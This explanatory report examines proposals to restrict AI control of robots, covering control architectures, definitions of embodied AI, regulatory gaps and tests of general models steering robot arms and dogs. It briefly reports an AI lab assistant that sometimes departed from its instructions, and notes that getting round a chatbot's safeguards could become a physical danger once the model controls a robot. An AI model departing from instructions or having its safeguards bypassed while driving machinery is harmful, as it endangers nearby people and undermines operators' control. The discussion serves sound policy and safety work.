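# Restricting AI Control of Robots: The Arguments and What a Law Would Need to Cover

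## How AI systems control physical machines

A robot is a machine that moves around or handles objects under software control. For most of the industry's history, people wrote that software for one machine and one job, such as welding the same seam on every car. AI models now do part of this work. Some companies train models to turn camera images directly into robot movements. Researchers have also connected robots to general-purpose models built to work with text, images and code. An AI system that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine is called embodied AI, or physical AI.

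Lawmakers have begun to ask which machines AI systems should control. An embodiment restriction is any rule that limits which AI systems may control which machines, in which places, or with what physical power. Judging such a rule takes some knowledge of engineering, because "control" covers several jobs. Different programs can do these jobs, and some can run on computers far from the robot.

### From an instruction to a moving joint

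The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, wrote *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) with the drafters of bills in mind. The paper divides a robot's work into motions, actions and tasks. A motion is a single physical movement. An action, such as picking up a plate, is a sequence of motions. A task, such as loading the dishwasher, is a sequence of actions.

Control starts with sensors. Cameras and distance sensors detect the plates, the rack and anything in the way. Encoders measure the position of each joint, and torque sensors measure the load on it. On a legged robot, accelerometers and gyroscopes help with balance.

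The control system, meaning the software and firmware that decide how the robot moves and acts, then has three jobs. Action planning breaks the task into actions, such as pulling out the rack, picking up the large plate and setting it in the back row. Motion planning breaks each action into motions, such as reaching, closing the gripper and lifting, and adjusts them if the plate has slid a few centimetres. Motion control makes the joints carry out each motion accurately, correcting small errors along the way without changing which motion the robot makes.

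The controller, which is the computer that runs the control system, sends a command to a servo drive, and the drive feeds a precise electrical current to a servo motor. The motor spins fast but with little torque, or turning force. A reducer, usually a set of gears, lowers the speed by a fixed ratio and increases the torque, and an output bearing carries the weight of the next segment of the arm. The motor, reducer and bearing together make up an actuator, the component that turns a control signal into movement or force. Many actuators also contain a brake that closes when the power goes off and holds the joint in place. The end effector, at the far end of the arm, is the gripper or other tool that touches the plate.

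*Introducing Helix 02*, from the US robot company Figure, describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with no human intervention. The top layer of its software interprets the scene and the instruction and puts the behaviours in order. The middle layer turns sensor data into target positions for every joint in the body, 200 times a second. The bottom layer is a small neural network that keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The description is useful for showing how the layers fit together, but the demonstration is the company's own, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rates or number of attempts.

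These speeds matter for any law that calls for human control. Over four minutes, the middle layer issues about 48,000 sets of joint targets and the bottom layer about 240,000 sets of commands, too many for anyone to approve one by one. Figure counted 61 actions in the same four minutes, or roughly one every four seconds. A person could watch at that pace and interrupt, but would have little time to think. Advance human approval is realistic mainly for the whole task, or for a plan the robot presents before it starts.

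### Who does the planning

Robots differ in how much of this work a person does. The table sets out the main arrangements, with the kitchen as the example.

| Type of control | Who plans the actions | Who plans the motions | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | A person, in advance | A person, in advance | The arm follows the same path every time, whether or not a plate is there |
| Teleoperated | A person, live | A person, live | Someone at a distance steers the arm |
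| Low-autonomy | A person, who specifies every possible sequence | Software | The arm finds each plate by camera, then follows a set routine |
| High-autonomy | Software | Software | The robot works out what to load, in what order and where |

The Foundation for American Innovation classifies both scripted and teleoperated machines as non-autonomous because a person does all the planning. The two can look very different. A teleoperated humanoid may fold shirts and chat with visitors while its software only controls its motion, so a video of a dexterous robot is weak evidence of a capable AI.

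A robot's autonomy depends on its software, so the same robot can change category overnight. A humanoid that a remote operator steers one day can run a high-autonomy control system the next. New skills can also be easy to add. According to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a model that already folded towels and sorted packages learned to load dishes from new data, with no new algorithms.

A software download won't turn a twenty-year-old welding arm into a general-purpose helper. Traditional industrial robots run on proprietary controllers that make it hard to add outside software, and high-autonomy systems usually need powerful graphics chips on board. But a download might do this for a recent humanoid with spare computing power, and a law that regulates only what a robot does on the day of sale would not cover the change.

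### AI models as controllers

Much of the recent progress comes from vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction directly to robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. A language model writes by predicting one token, a short piece of text, after another. Many vision-language-action models produce movement the same way. Developers divide the range of possible movements into small steps, assign a token to each, and train the model to predict the next one. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this approach could bring robotics its "ChatGPT moment", a sudden jump in capability and use.

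Predicting movements one token at a time is slow, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of tokens. *ActionFlow* (2025), a paper on speeding up such models, describes the result as incompatible with the fast control that real-time robot tasks need. To get around this, some models output a batch of upcoming movements at once, and some systems leave the fastest work to a much smaller network, as Figure does with its bottom layer.

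Other systems use separate models for planning and movement. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model takes the instruction, observes the room, plans the steps and tracks progress. It directs a vision-language-action model, which controls the robot's movements. The reasoning model can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and it can coordinate more than one robot.

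A general-purpose model can also control a robot without any robot training. Most working robots come with a command interface through which outside software can move them and read their sensors. A robot-use agent is a general-purpose model that operates a robot through such an interface, as a tool, without being part of the machine. In *RACAS*, Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (2026) built one from GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. They adapted the agent to a new robot without changing code or retraining a model, by writing three text files: a description of the robot, a list of the actions it could take, and the task.

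The system works in a loop. One copy of the model generates a question about the scene, such as whether the target is in view, and another answers in words from the camera image. The first then picks one action from the list, such as "move forwards", and a third copy updates a running memory of what has happened. Ashley and colleagues used this system to drive a wheeled robot, an experimental jointed limb and an underwater vehicle. The tasks involved only finding or approaching objects, not handling them, and the robots managed just one action every five to ten seconds, mostly because of the wait for OpenAI's servers. The researchers expect production use to need custom engineering. The tests leave open how much better current models do, but the set-up shows that a chatbot needs little more than an interface to control a motor.

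It also complicates the table above. A robot that takes live commands from a person is non-autonomous. If a general-purpose model replaces that person, the combination becomes high-autonomy, even though the robot and its installed software have not changed.

### What has to run on the robot

Large models need more computing power than a robot can easily carry, which gives developers a strong reason to run them in data centres. Waiting for a reply over the internet takes too long for a humanoid that corrects its balance every thousandth of a second, but is acceptable for decisions that can wait a second or so, such as which plate to pick up next. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that only motion control strictly has to run on the robot, though most high-autonomy robots today also plan their actions on board.

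*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting control between a large model in the cloud and a small network on the robot. The large model receives camera images late and sends back a compressed summary of the task. The small network combines the latest summary with the current camera image, so the robot never stops to wait. During training, the researchers gave the large model both current and outdated images and required the same correct movement from each. This pushed the large model towards information that stays true for a while, such as the goal, and left moment-to-moment corrections to the small network.

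Peng and colleagues then tested their system on a real arm that picked up and placed objects. With no added delay, their system and a rival method called VLASH both succeeded in 100% of trials in a static setting and 90% in a dynamic one. With a full second of added network delay, their system still succeeded in 80% and 70% of trials, while VLASH failed every trial. The exact percentages are imprecise because each variant had only ten trials, but the large gap between the methods suggests that a distant model can do much of the control if engineers design for the delay.

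Developers are also building models that run entirely on the robot, such as a vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind that needs no network connection. According to its fact sheet, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model derives from Gemma, the company's family of models for local devices. Parada reports that it adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. A law that covered only data centres would therefore miss models like this one, while inspecting only the robots would miss a planner that runs in the cloud.

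### Fences and force limits

The typical older industrial robot was an arm on a fixed base with little or no sensing. It repeated its programmed movements even if someone was in the way, so factories kept people out with a fence whose gate shut the robot off when it opened.

Collaborative robots, or cobots, protect people by limiting the arm's speed and force instead of fencing it off. A person can work beside the arm if it moves slowly enough, pushes gently enough and stops on contact. Cobots tend to handle lighter loads, and some have extra encoders or torque sensors in the joints to detect a collision quickly.

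Fences and force limits are attractive because they don't depend on the software's judgement. A fence works however badly the program behaves, and so does a force limit if it is built into hardware or separate safety circuits that the main program can't change. Both methods are poorly suited to mobile manipulators, which are robots that can both move around and handle objects. These robots are designed to leave the fenced area, and one that has to lift heavy objects can't be limited to low force. They are also harder to stop safely. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes hold it still, but a two-legged robot has to balance constantly and may fall on someone nearby if it loses power.

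Developers have responded by moving some of the safety work into the AI. Parada describes a reasoning model that detects people nearby and brings the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. This allows more flexible work than a fence does, but the protection is only as reliable as the model, which is a drawback if the model itself is the concern.

### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide operated a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%, and the United States came second with almost 38,500. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

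For robots outside factories, the International Federation of Robotics reports sales rather than the number in use. Its *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales at almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household chores. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers and are not scaled up to the whole industry.

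Manufacturers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids, the machines that figure most in arguments about restriction, while factories installed more than 85 times as many industrial robots. The International Federation of Robotics adds that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require teleoperation. The federation sorts robots by use and form, so its totals don't show how many run a high-autonomy control system. Probably only a small fraction do, so a rule on such systems would be in place before most of the machines it governs exist.

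### Four degrees of restriction

Proposals to restrict AI control of robots differ mainly in how much they would forbid. From the strictest to the mildest, they come in four degrees:

1. No AI control of machinery. *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, a commentator's blog post, holds that AI must not have robot bodies or operate ground or sea vehicles, and warns that even assembly-plant robots could be dangerous unless humans fully control them. Scripted and teleoperated machines would survive such a ban. Depending on the definition of AI, a warehouse cart that steers itself around boxes might not.

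2. No very capable AI in controllers. Narrow software could go on running robots, but a general-purpose model above some level of capability could not. The kitchen robot could keep a model that knows only about dishes. Drafters would have to set the level, and to decide whether the rule also covers a model in a data centre that sends the robot its plan.

3. Bans on certain combinations of capabilities. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, worry most about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, in robots with high mobility, dexterous hands and plenty of onboard computing. Under a ban of this kind, a model that may not run a humanoid might still run an arm that can't leave the kitchen counter. The researchers see few if any such bans that would carry no risk to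 economic competitiveness.

4. Conditions on use. Here any AI may control any machine, provided that the maker or operator meets certain requirements. Vermeer and colleagues favour mandatory levels of security, alongside bans on the riskiest combinations. Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification, and for clearer rules on who pays when a robot causes harm.

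## The line between software agents and embodied systems

All four degrees of restriction depend on distinguishing AI that controls a machine from AI that does not. A humanoid robot that plans how to wash the dishes is clearly on one side and a chatbot that drafts letters is on the other, but many systems fall between them. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and choose their own actions. Some already order experiments from robotic laboratories, and others run parts of industrial plants. Whether these agents count as embodied depends on which definition a lawmaker adopts.

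### Three definitions

Perlo and colleagues define embodied AI as systems "grounded in the physical world" that "learn through perception and action". They place it where classical robotics and agentic AI overlap. A classical robot, such as a factory arm, has a body but little ability to reason, while an agentic system, such as a virtual assistant, can reason and plan but has no body. They concede that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term that sets recent work apart from traditional robotics.

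Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the physical AI safety lab Convergent Robotics, use a less demanding definition. They include any AI that acts directly on the physical world through a device with at least one actuator and some autonomy. Robots, drones, self-driving cars and autonomous production systems all qualify. The machine doesn't have to learn or look like a robot. They exclude AI that acts through people.

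*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines "embodiment gain" as the improvement in a model's capabilities when someone connects it to actuators and sensors. It is one of several "non-model gains", which come from something other than a better model, such as more computing time per answer or better surrounding software. The term describes a change in what a model can do rather than a class of machine, so the same model can have an embodiment gain in one workshop and none in another.

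### Seven hard cases

None of these authors goes through all seven cases below, so most of the answers are inferences from their wording.

| Case | Perlo and colleagues: embodied AI? | Alt and colleagues: physical AI? | Goemans and colleagues: embodiment gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells a mechanic how to repair an engine | No | No | No |
| An agent moves a robot through its programming interface | Yes, if model and robot count as one system | Yes | Yes |
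| An agent orders experiments from an automated laboratory | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Software adjusts the valves in a plant | Probably not | Yes, if it has some autonomy | Only if someone connected an existing model |
| A 3D printer prints a file | No | No | No |
| A person steers a humanoid and its AI only advises | No | No | No, though the model gains the robot's cameras |
| A thermostat | No | Depends on what counts as AI | No |

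The definitions agree about advice and about the printer, and nearly agree about the robot with a programming interface. They disagree about laboratories and plants. A controller that practised on a simulated gas plant arguably learns through perception and action, which fits part of Perlo and colleagues' wording, but a gas plant isn't a robot, so the case falls outside the overlap they describe. Embodiment gain compares a model before and after someone connects it to hardware, so it can't be applied to a controller built for one plant, which has no earlier state to compare.

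### Advice that a person carries out

The mechanic's chatbot falls outside all three definitions because a person does the moving. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an industrial version, built by engineers at the power equipment maker GE Vernova and used at two gas power plants. The assistant explains to operators how the control logic works but doesn't move anything itself. Fixed software traces the connections through a map of the controls, which at one site has 221,000 nodes across seven controllers. The language model helps to interpret some questions and explains the evidence that the software finds.

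Advice can still cause physical harm. Fu and Gabriel warn that naming the wrong cause can mislead the people responding to an incident. The best reason to leave advice out of a rule on robots is that a person has a chance to check it, but this reason weakens as the person does less. An operator who follows every suggestion from a humanoid's AI has left the action planning to software. Someone who presses "print" on a design they can't read has done the same, and under Alt and colleagues' definition, whether the AI acted directly may depend on that one press.

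*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, explains why a person's presence guarantees little. Someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in a detailed command, and someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A definition based only on whether a person is between the AI and the robot doesn't distinguish an attentive engineer from a bored one who clicks through every approval. It also leaves out everything a capable AI might achieve through people it hired or persuaded.

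### Laboratories that take orders from AI

Automated laboratories are the best-documented hard case. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes experiments that GPT-5 ran at a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The experiments aimed to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 is an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken.

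GPT-5 designed the experiments in batches. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A software check filtered out designs that the laboratory couldn't run, for example because of the plate layout or the amount of a chemical. Ginkgo's software then turned the design into instructions for the instruments, and robotic arms and a transport track moved the plates between them. The results went back to GPT-5, which interpreted them and designed the next batch. In six months the system tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

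People prepared and loaded the chemicals, improved the DNA template and the cell extract, and bought some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reasonably cautions against crediting the AI with all of the gains. But this caution is more about who deserves the credit than who was in control, since GPT-5 still chose the contents of tens of thousands of physical reactions.

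OpenAI calls this a closed-loop autonomous system, but by the usual test for robots it barely counts as autonomous. GPT-5 chose what to mix, Ginkgo's software set the sequence of instrument steps, and the robots carried it out. A law aimed at high-autonomy control systems, which plan their own actions, could easily fail to cover this system. Yet one of the dangers Alt and colleagues list is a laboratory system that makes and releases hazardous compounds, whether by accident, on its own initiative or on command. That danger depends far more on what is mixed than on how sophisticated the robot's movements are.

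Other laboratories draw the line at what an agent may do without permission. Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, built a chemistry agent that submits measurement jobs, interprets the data and flags failed experiments, all within limits that people set for the campaign. Any operation that would change the state of the laboratory needs authorisation and validation, and leaves an auditable record. The agent's ranking of oxidants matched the one from conventional scripted analysis, and chemists confirmed its readings of the data.

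The extra checks are justified because mistakes can do more harm in a laboratory than in a chat. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) contrasts a false sentence, which is merely undesirable, with a wrong laboratory command, which can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Zhu and Cai describe tests of the Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant, which operates atomic-force microscopes, in which good answers to questions about the field did not reliably lead to competent laboratory work. The system also sometimes departed from its instructions, which its developers called "sleepwalking". Zhu and Cai conclude that such laboratories have shown that AI can do bounded work, but not that people can safely leave it unattended.

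### Valves, factories and thermostats

In October 2025 the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and adjusting to the results, and are not language models. They practised on a simulator before controlling the plant. Yokogawa connected them to its existing control system so that the plant's safety functions stayed in place. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) gives the companies' initial results: 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, about 5% less electricity, and far less manual intervention.

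A mistake in a gas plant could hurt more people than a clumsy humanoid robot could. If a restriction is meant to keep AI away from dangerous physical power, it makes little sense to cover the humanoid and leave out the plant. Leaving out the plant does make sense if the worry is about machines that can go anywhere and do anything, since a gas plant can do only one thing.

Language models are moving into factories too. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, describes a system in which each factory module has its own agent. The agent can call on the module's skills through a software server. It can work offline, writing a fixed production sequence for the machines to follow, or online, operating live machines and dealing with faults as they come up. The agents diagnosed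 faults even though nobody had written instructions for handling them.

Government advice is more cautious. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, sorts AI by its distance from the physical process. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervisory systems at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. In late 2025, language models typically worked at the business levels, while narrower predictive models worked at lower levels. The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Live control like that tested by Köhle and colleagues brings language models much closer to the machinery.

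Sorting by level avoids any argument about what a robot is, but it doesn't settle what counts as AI. A thermostat that opens a radiator valve has an actuator and acts without human approval, so it falls outside Alt and colleagues' definition only because that definition is limited to AI. But CISA and its partners class ladder logic, the simple rule-based programming in much industrial equipment, as a form of AI that doesn't use machine learning. Their guidance focuses on machine learning and language models, but a carelessly drafted statute might cover ladder logic too.

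Zhu and Cai prefer to grade systems on three scales:

- delegated authority, which runs from making recommendations, through acting with approval, to acting directly;
- temporal persistence, which is how far goals, memory and access rights last from one step or session to the next;
- environmental coupling, which runs from simulations that anyone can reset to physical places where damage is hard to undo.

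This approach handles the advised operator and the laboratory agent better than a yes-or-no test does. The thermostat still scores rather high, since it acts without approval, runs for years and changes a real room. Alt and colleagues handle the thermostat more easily because they keep their definition broad but tie the degree of risk to how sophisticated the AI is, how freely the device can move and how far it can act as an agent. A thermostat is near the bottom on all three, and a humanoid robot controlled by a leading AI model is near the top.

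### Any networked robot as a tool

Isola (2026), an AI researcher at MIT, argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that a machine could soon become embodied AI without any change to its hardware. Isola is referring to robot-use agents like the one Ashley and colleagues built, and compares the model to a puppeteer.

Many researchers thought that language models might plan for a robot but couldn't fully control one, because they were too slow and too poor at reasoning about space and cause. Isola thinks newer models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra are starting to overcome these limits. Isola's larger claim is that robotic ability would then spread quickly. Most robot intelligence today runs on the machine itself and is customised to it, so putting AI into a robot is a deliberate decision that takes substantial engineering. A cloud model isn't tuned to any particular body, so it might control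 a car as easily as a factory arm. The data centres to run it already exist, and the robot would need no new sensors, actuators or chips. At most, it would need a software update to send its sensor data to the model and accept commands in return, so even a device with no intelligence today could gain it very quickly.

If this is right, embodiment depends less on a machine's design than on whether a model can reach the machine and has permission to use it. Isola concedes that the model's processing and the internet connection both add delay between commands. Isola also concedes that control by a language model may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most where safety is at stake, and that robots under such control still perform far worse than dedicated systems. Isola suspects that the delay and the unreliability can be overcome, but the essay's evidence is recent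 demonstrations, and much of its case is a forecast.

AI agents can't yet readily control every networked robot, because many older industrial robots have proprietary controllers that are hard to operate with outside software. That barrier is getting lower. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to find and operate physical devices. Any AI model can use the standard. A standard driver translates simple commands such as "get temperature" or "set temperature" for each machine. Users can add facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, and the driver produces a reference file describing the device's capabilities and safety limits.

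Anthropic reports that the standard cuts the time needed to connect equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. An agent at Carnegie Mellon University coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces, and ran experiments about three times faster than before. Universal Robots plans to support the standard, and Doosan Robotics is testing it on its arms. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with manufacturers on new devices with the interface preinstalled.

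These are early results from Anthropic and its partners, and they include failures. At the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude, Anthropic's model, to recognize that foam in the samples was a physical problem, not a software bug. Zhu and Cai stress that a common driver makes equipment easier to reach but doesn't improve a model's understanding of collisions or fluids. These limits are a good reason to doubt how well a model can control equipment, but they don't prevent anyone from connecting the two.

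### Rules that cover only the machine or only the model

Suppose a law requires approval for every robot sold with a high-autonomy control system. A maker could sell a plain arm with a well-documented interface and no planning software, and a customer could connect it to a cloud model the same day. The inspector would have approved the arm without the model that now controls it, or would never have seen the arm at all.

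Rules on the machine can still help if they limit the hardware itself, because a built-in cap on speed or force applies whichever model sends the command. Perlo and colleagues note that the EU's Machinery Regulation bars machinery from acting beyond its defined task and movement space. A limit on space can work similarly, but a limit on tasks is harder to apply to a machine that people buy because it has no fixed task. Physical limits also don't account for an action's purpose. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, which it could do slowly, gently and within its workspace.

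The same regulation shows how a machine rule can cover some software but not the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* notes that the regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. A remote model that only sends ordinary movement commands probably isn't a safety function, even if it decides everything the robot does.

A rule on the model has the opposite weakness, because developers and many regulators concentrate on testing a model before its release, and it is usually connected to a robot afterwards. Goemans and colleagues argue that a false statement, or a trick that gets round a chatbot's safeguards, can become a physical danger once the model controls a robot arm. No developer can test its model on every machine that customers might connect. A rule for very capable general models would also leave out the agents at Fadhili, which are specialised,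 and perhaps the smaller models that run entirely on a robot.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model is still the main place to apply controls, because many of the most impressive systems depend on a leading model. They agree that rules on models should stay, but want other rules as well. The objection is strong for robots that rely on the cloud, since the few companies that provide the best models could refuse or monitor such uses. It is much weaker for robots that use models anyone can download.

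Scripts written by AI are a problem for both kinds of rule. While testing the hardware standard, Anthropic watched Claude adjust a laser, check the effect through a camera and try again. Claude then wrote a fixed program that aligned the laser with a single command, without further reasoning. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller that brings a laser back to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Once such a program is written, it may run without an AI model to regulate. It would then resemble the scripted robots that even a total ban on AI control would allow, except that no person planned the movements. Drafters would have to decide whether writing the program counts as control.

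The remaining option is to regulate the connection between model and hardware, which means regulating the people who make it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that whoever builds a system around a model should take some of the responsibility when the combination is much more capable than the model alone. For robots, they would also involve others in the supply chain. They admit that it is hard to identify the relevant builders among so many. The hardware standard makes this even harder. At the University of Washington, for example, it was a PhD student who connected an agent to laboratory instruments.

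A rule on connections also needs to define permission precisely. An instruction like "Run the experiment" doesn't specify how much of a chemical the agent may use or which problems should make it stop. Zhu and Cai want permissions that software can enforce, specifying the equipment, the allowed operations, limits on quantity and time, and the steps that need approval. Isola expects that users would have to give permission before a model could operate their robot, but warns that hackers could also get in through the connection. The limits therefore have to apply even to commands sent with the right password.

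## How well general-purpose AI models control robots today

A rule on general-purpose models matters only if those models can do something useful or dangerous with a robot. In August 2025 a leading model couldn't connect to a robot without help. By November 2026 the best models handled everyday objects with a robot arm more reliably than models trained specially for the job. But they were slow and expensive, and they almost never got a simulated humanoid to load a dishwasher. Results also depend heavily on the software and sensors around the model, so a score is of little use unless readers know which model was tested, when, and with what set-up.

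### Programming a robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a day in August 2025 when eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, tried to make four-legged robots fetch a beach ball. They were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller. They then connected a laptop to the robot and wrote a program to steer it. Finally, they tried to write a program that would find and fetch the ball without a person steering.

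The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both finished, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without it gave up on the easiest method because of a false claim online, and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Claude's team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. A test of two teams on one day is too small to give a reliable figure for the speed-up, and the team without Claude may have done unusually badly because its members were used to working with Claude every day.

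In the first *Project Fetch* experiment, two teams of people programmed a robot, one with Claude's help and one without. Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, couldn't do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ten months later, in a follow-up also called *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 did the programming. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it.

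Opus 4.7 got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but did not control the ball well enough to bring it back. The tasks it did quickly were mostly software work, such as reading the camera and detecting the ball, and none required it to work out how the legs should move. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can quickly take charge of an unfamiliar machine, which Isola's account of robot-use agents depends on, but weak evidence about dexterity.

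### Moving the joints or steering a controller

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested the physical side in July. They gave twelve models control of several bodies, mostly in simulation: toy problems such as balancing a pendulum, a robot dog, a Unitree G1 humanoid and a robot arm. The models had up to four ways to control them:

- direct control, in which the model chooses each force or movement itself;
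- programmatic control, in which the model writes a program that chooses them;
- policy control, in which the model gives high-level commands to a pretrained controller, a separate neural network that turns them into coordinated joint movements;
- reinforcement learning supervision, in which the model designs the training for a new controller and then uses the result.

The models' composite scores across robot bodies and tasks ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. When the models controlled the arm directly in kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, at 5.5%, and many models never succeeded. Newer models got further before failing and more often reached and grasped the right object. The humanoid was harder to control. No model got it up from a collapsed position, although newer models were better at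 keeping it balanced when it started upright.

The models performed better with a pretrained controller. With a ready-made walking controller, they could steer the robot dog through simple navigation tasks, and Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of eleven that included mazes and searches. For the robot arm, Berman and colleagues paired each model with a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct, which proposed movements that the general model could accept, change or replace. Every general model did far better with MolmoAct than alone.

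The general models all did worse than MolmoAct by itself, though, because they overruled good suggestions. They were useful only on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, where the strongest of them had some success. Smaller aids also helped. A pointer that reported which object was under it, and how far away the object was, raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten arm tasks from 6% to 32%.

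The models made more basic mistakes when controlling a real robot dog. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly judged that a small bin was out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot. No model completed a lap of the office corridors.

The models' weak scores for moving a robot's joints directly are not reassuring, because pretrained walking controllers are widely available for commercial robot dogs and a customer can easily use one instead.

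### The latency gap

In these tests, a legged robot needed a command about every 12 milliseconds to stay upright. Models that answered without extended reasoning could produce one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which was 200 to 400 times too slow. Their speed would have to double about eight times to close the gap.

Berman and colleagues gave a model direct control of a simulated humanoid robot and paused the simulator while the model worked out each command. The robot still lay on the floor, so faster chips alone would not have got it up.

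The gap matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, since nothing falls over while the arm waits. The researchers let the simulator run without pauses in the arm tests, and they consider a stationary arm in a laboratory or light manufacturing a plausible use already. A model can also avoid the gap in the fast part of the work by writing a program or directing a controller that someone else has trained. The gap is a serious obstacle only when the model tries to balance the robot itself. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lasted five seconds when it took over a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second.

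### Perfect information and repeated attempts

*Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu, January 2026) reported much better arm results six months before Anthropic reported its poor ones. Its agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in 84.9%, 85.7% and 96% of tasks on three simulated benchmarks. One of these was LIBERO, from which Anthropic adapted its kitchen tasks. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5, and none of the models it tested got above 5.5% on those tasks without help.

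The two teams gave their models very different jobs. Anthropic's models had to find the plate in a camera image and then send one small movement at a time. Tsui and colleagues gave their agent the exact position of every object, and it wrote a whole script of target positions for the simulator's controllers to reach.

The January agent also learned after each script whether the task had succeeded, and it could revise and rerun the script until it did. This took between 2 and 26 attempts on average, depending on the benchmark and its difficulty. Its LIBERO score was 70.6% with a limit of ten attempts and 84.9% without a limit.

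The agent was given coordinates and a signal that confirmed success, and its mistakes could be undone. A robot in a kitchen would have none of these advantages. Even with them, the agent failed at tasks that required sub-centimetre accuracy, and it never inserted a peg into its hole. This suggests that by January Opus 4.5 could already plan a manipulation task well, but was limited by its ability to see the scene and move precisely.

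### Real arms since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and within days people were posting videos of it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, explains that earlier general models mostly gave instructions for a robotics model to carry out, whereas Astra specified the gripper's positions itself. Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. But it paused for seconds before each movement, and one researcher Williams interviewed called it "not very useful" for now.

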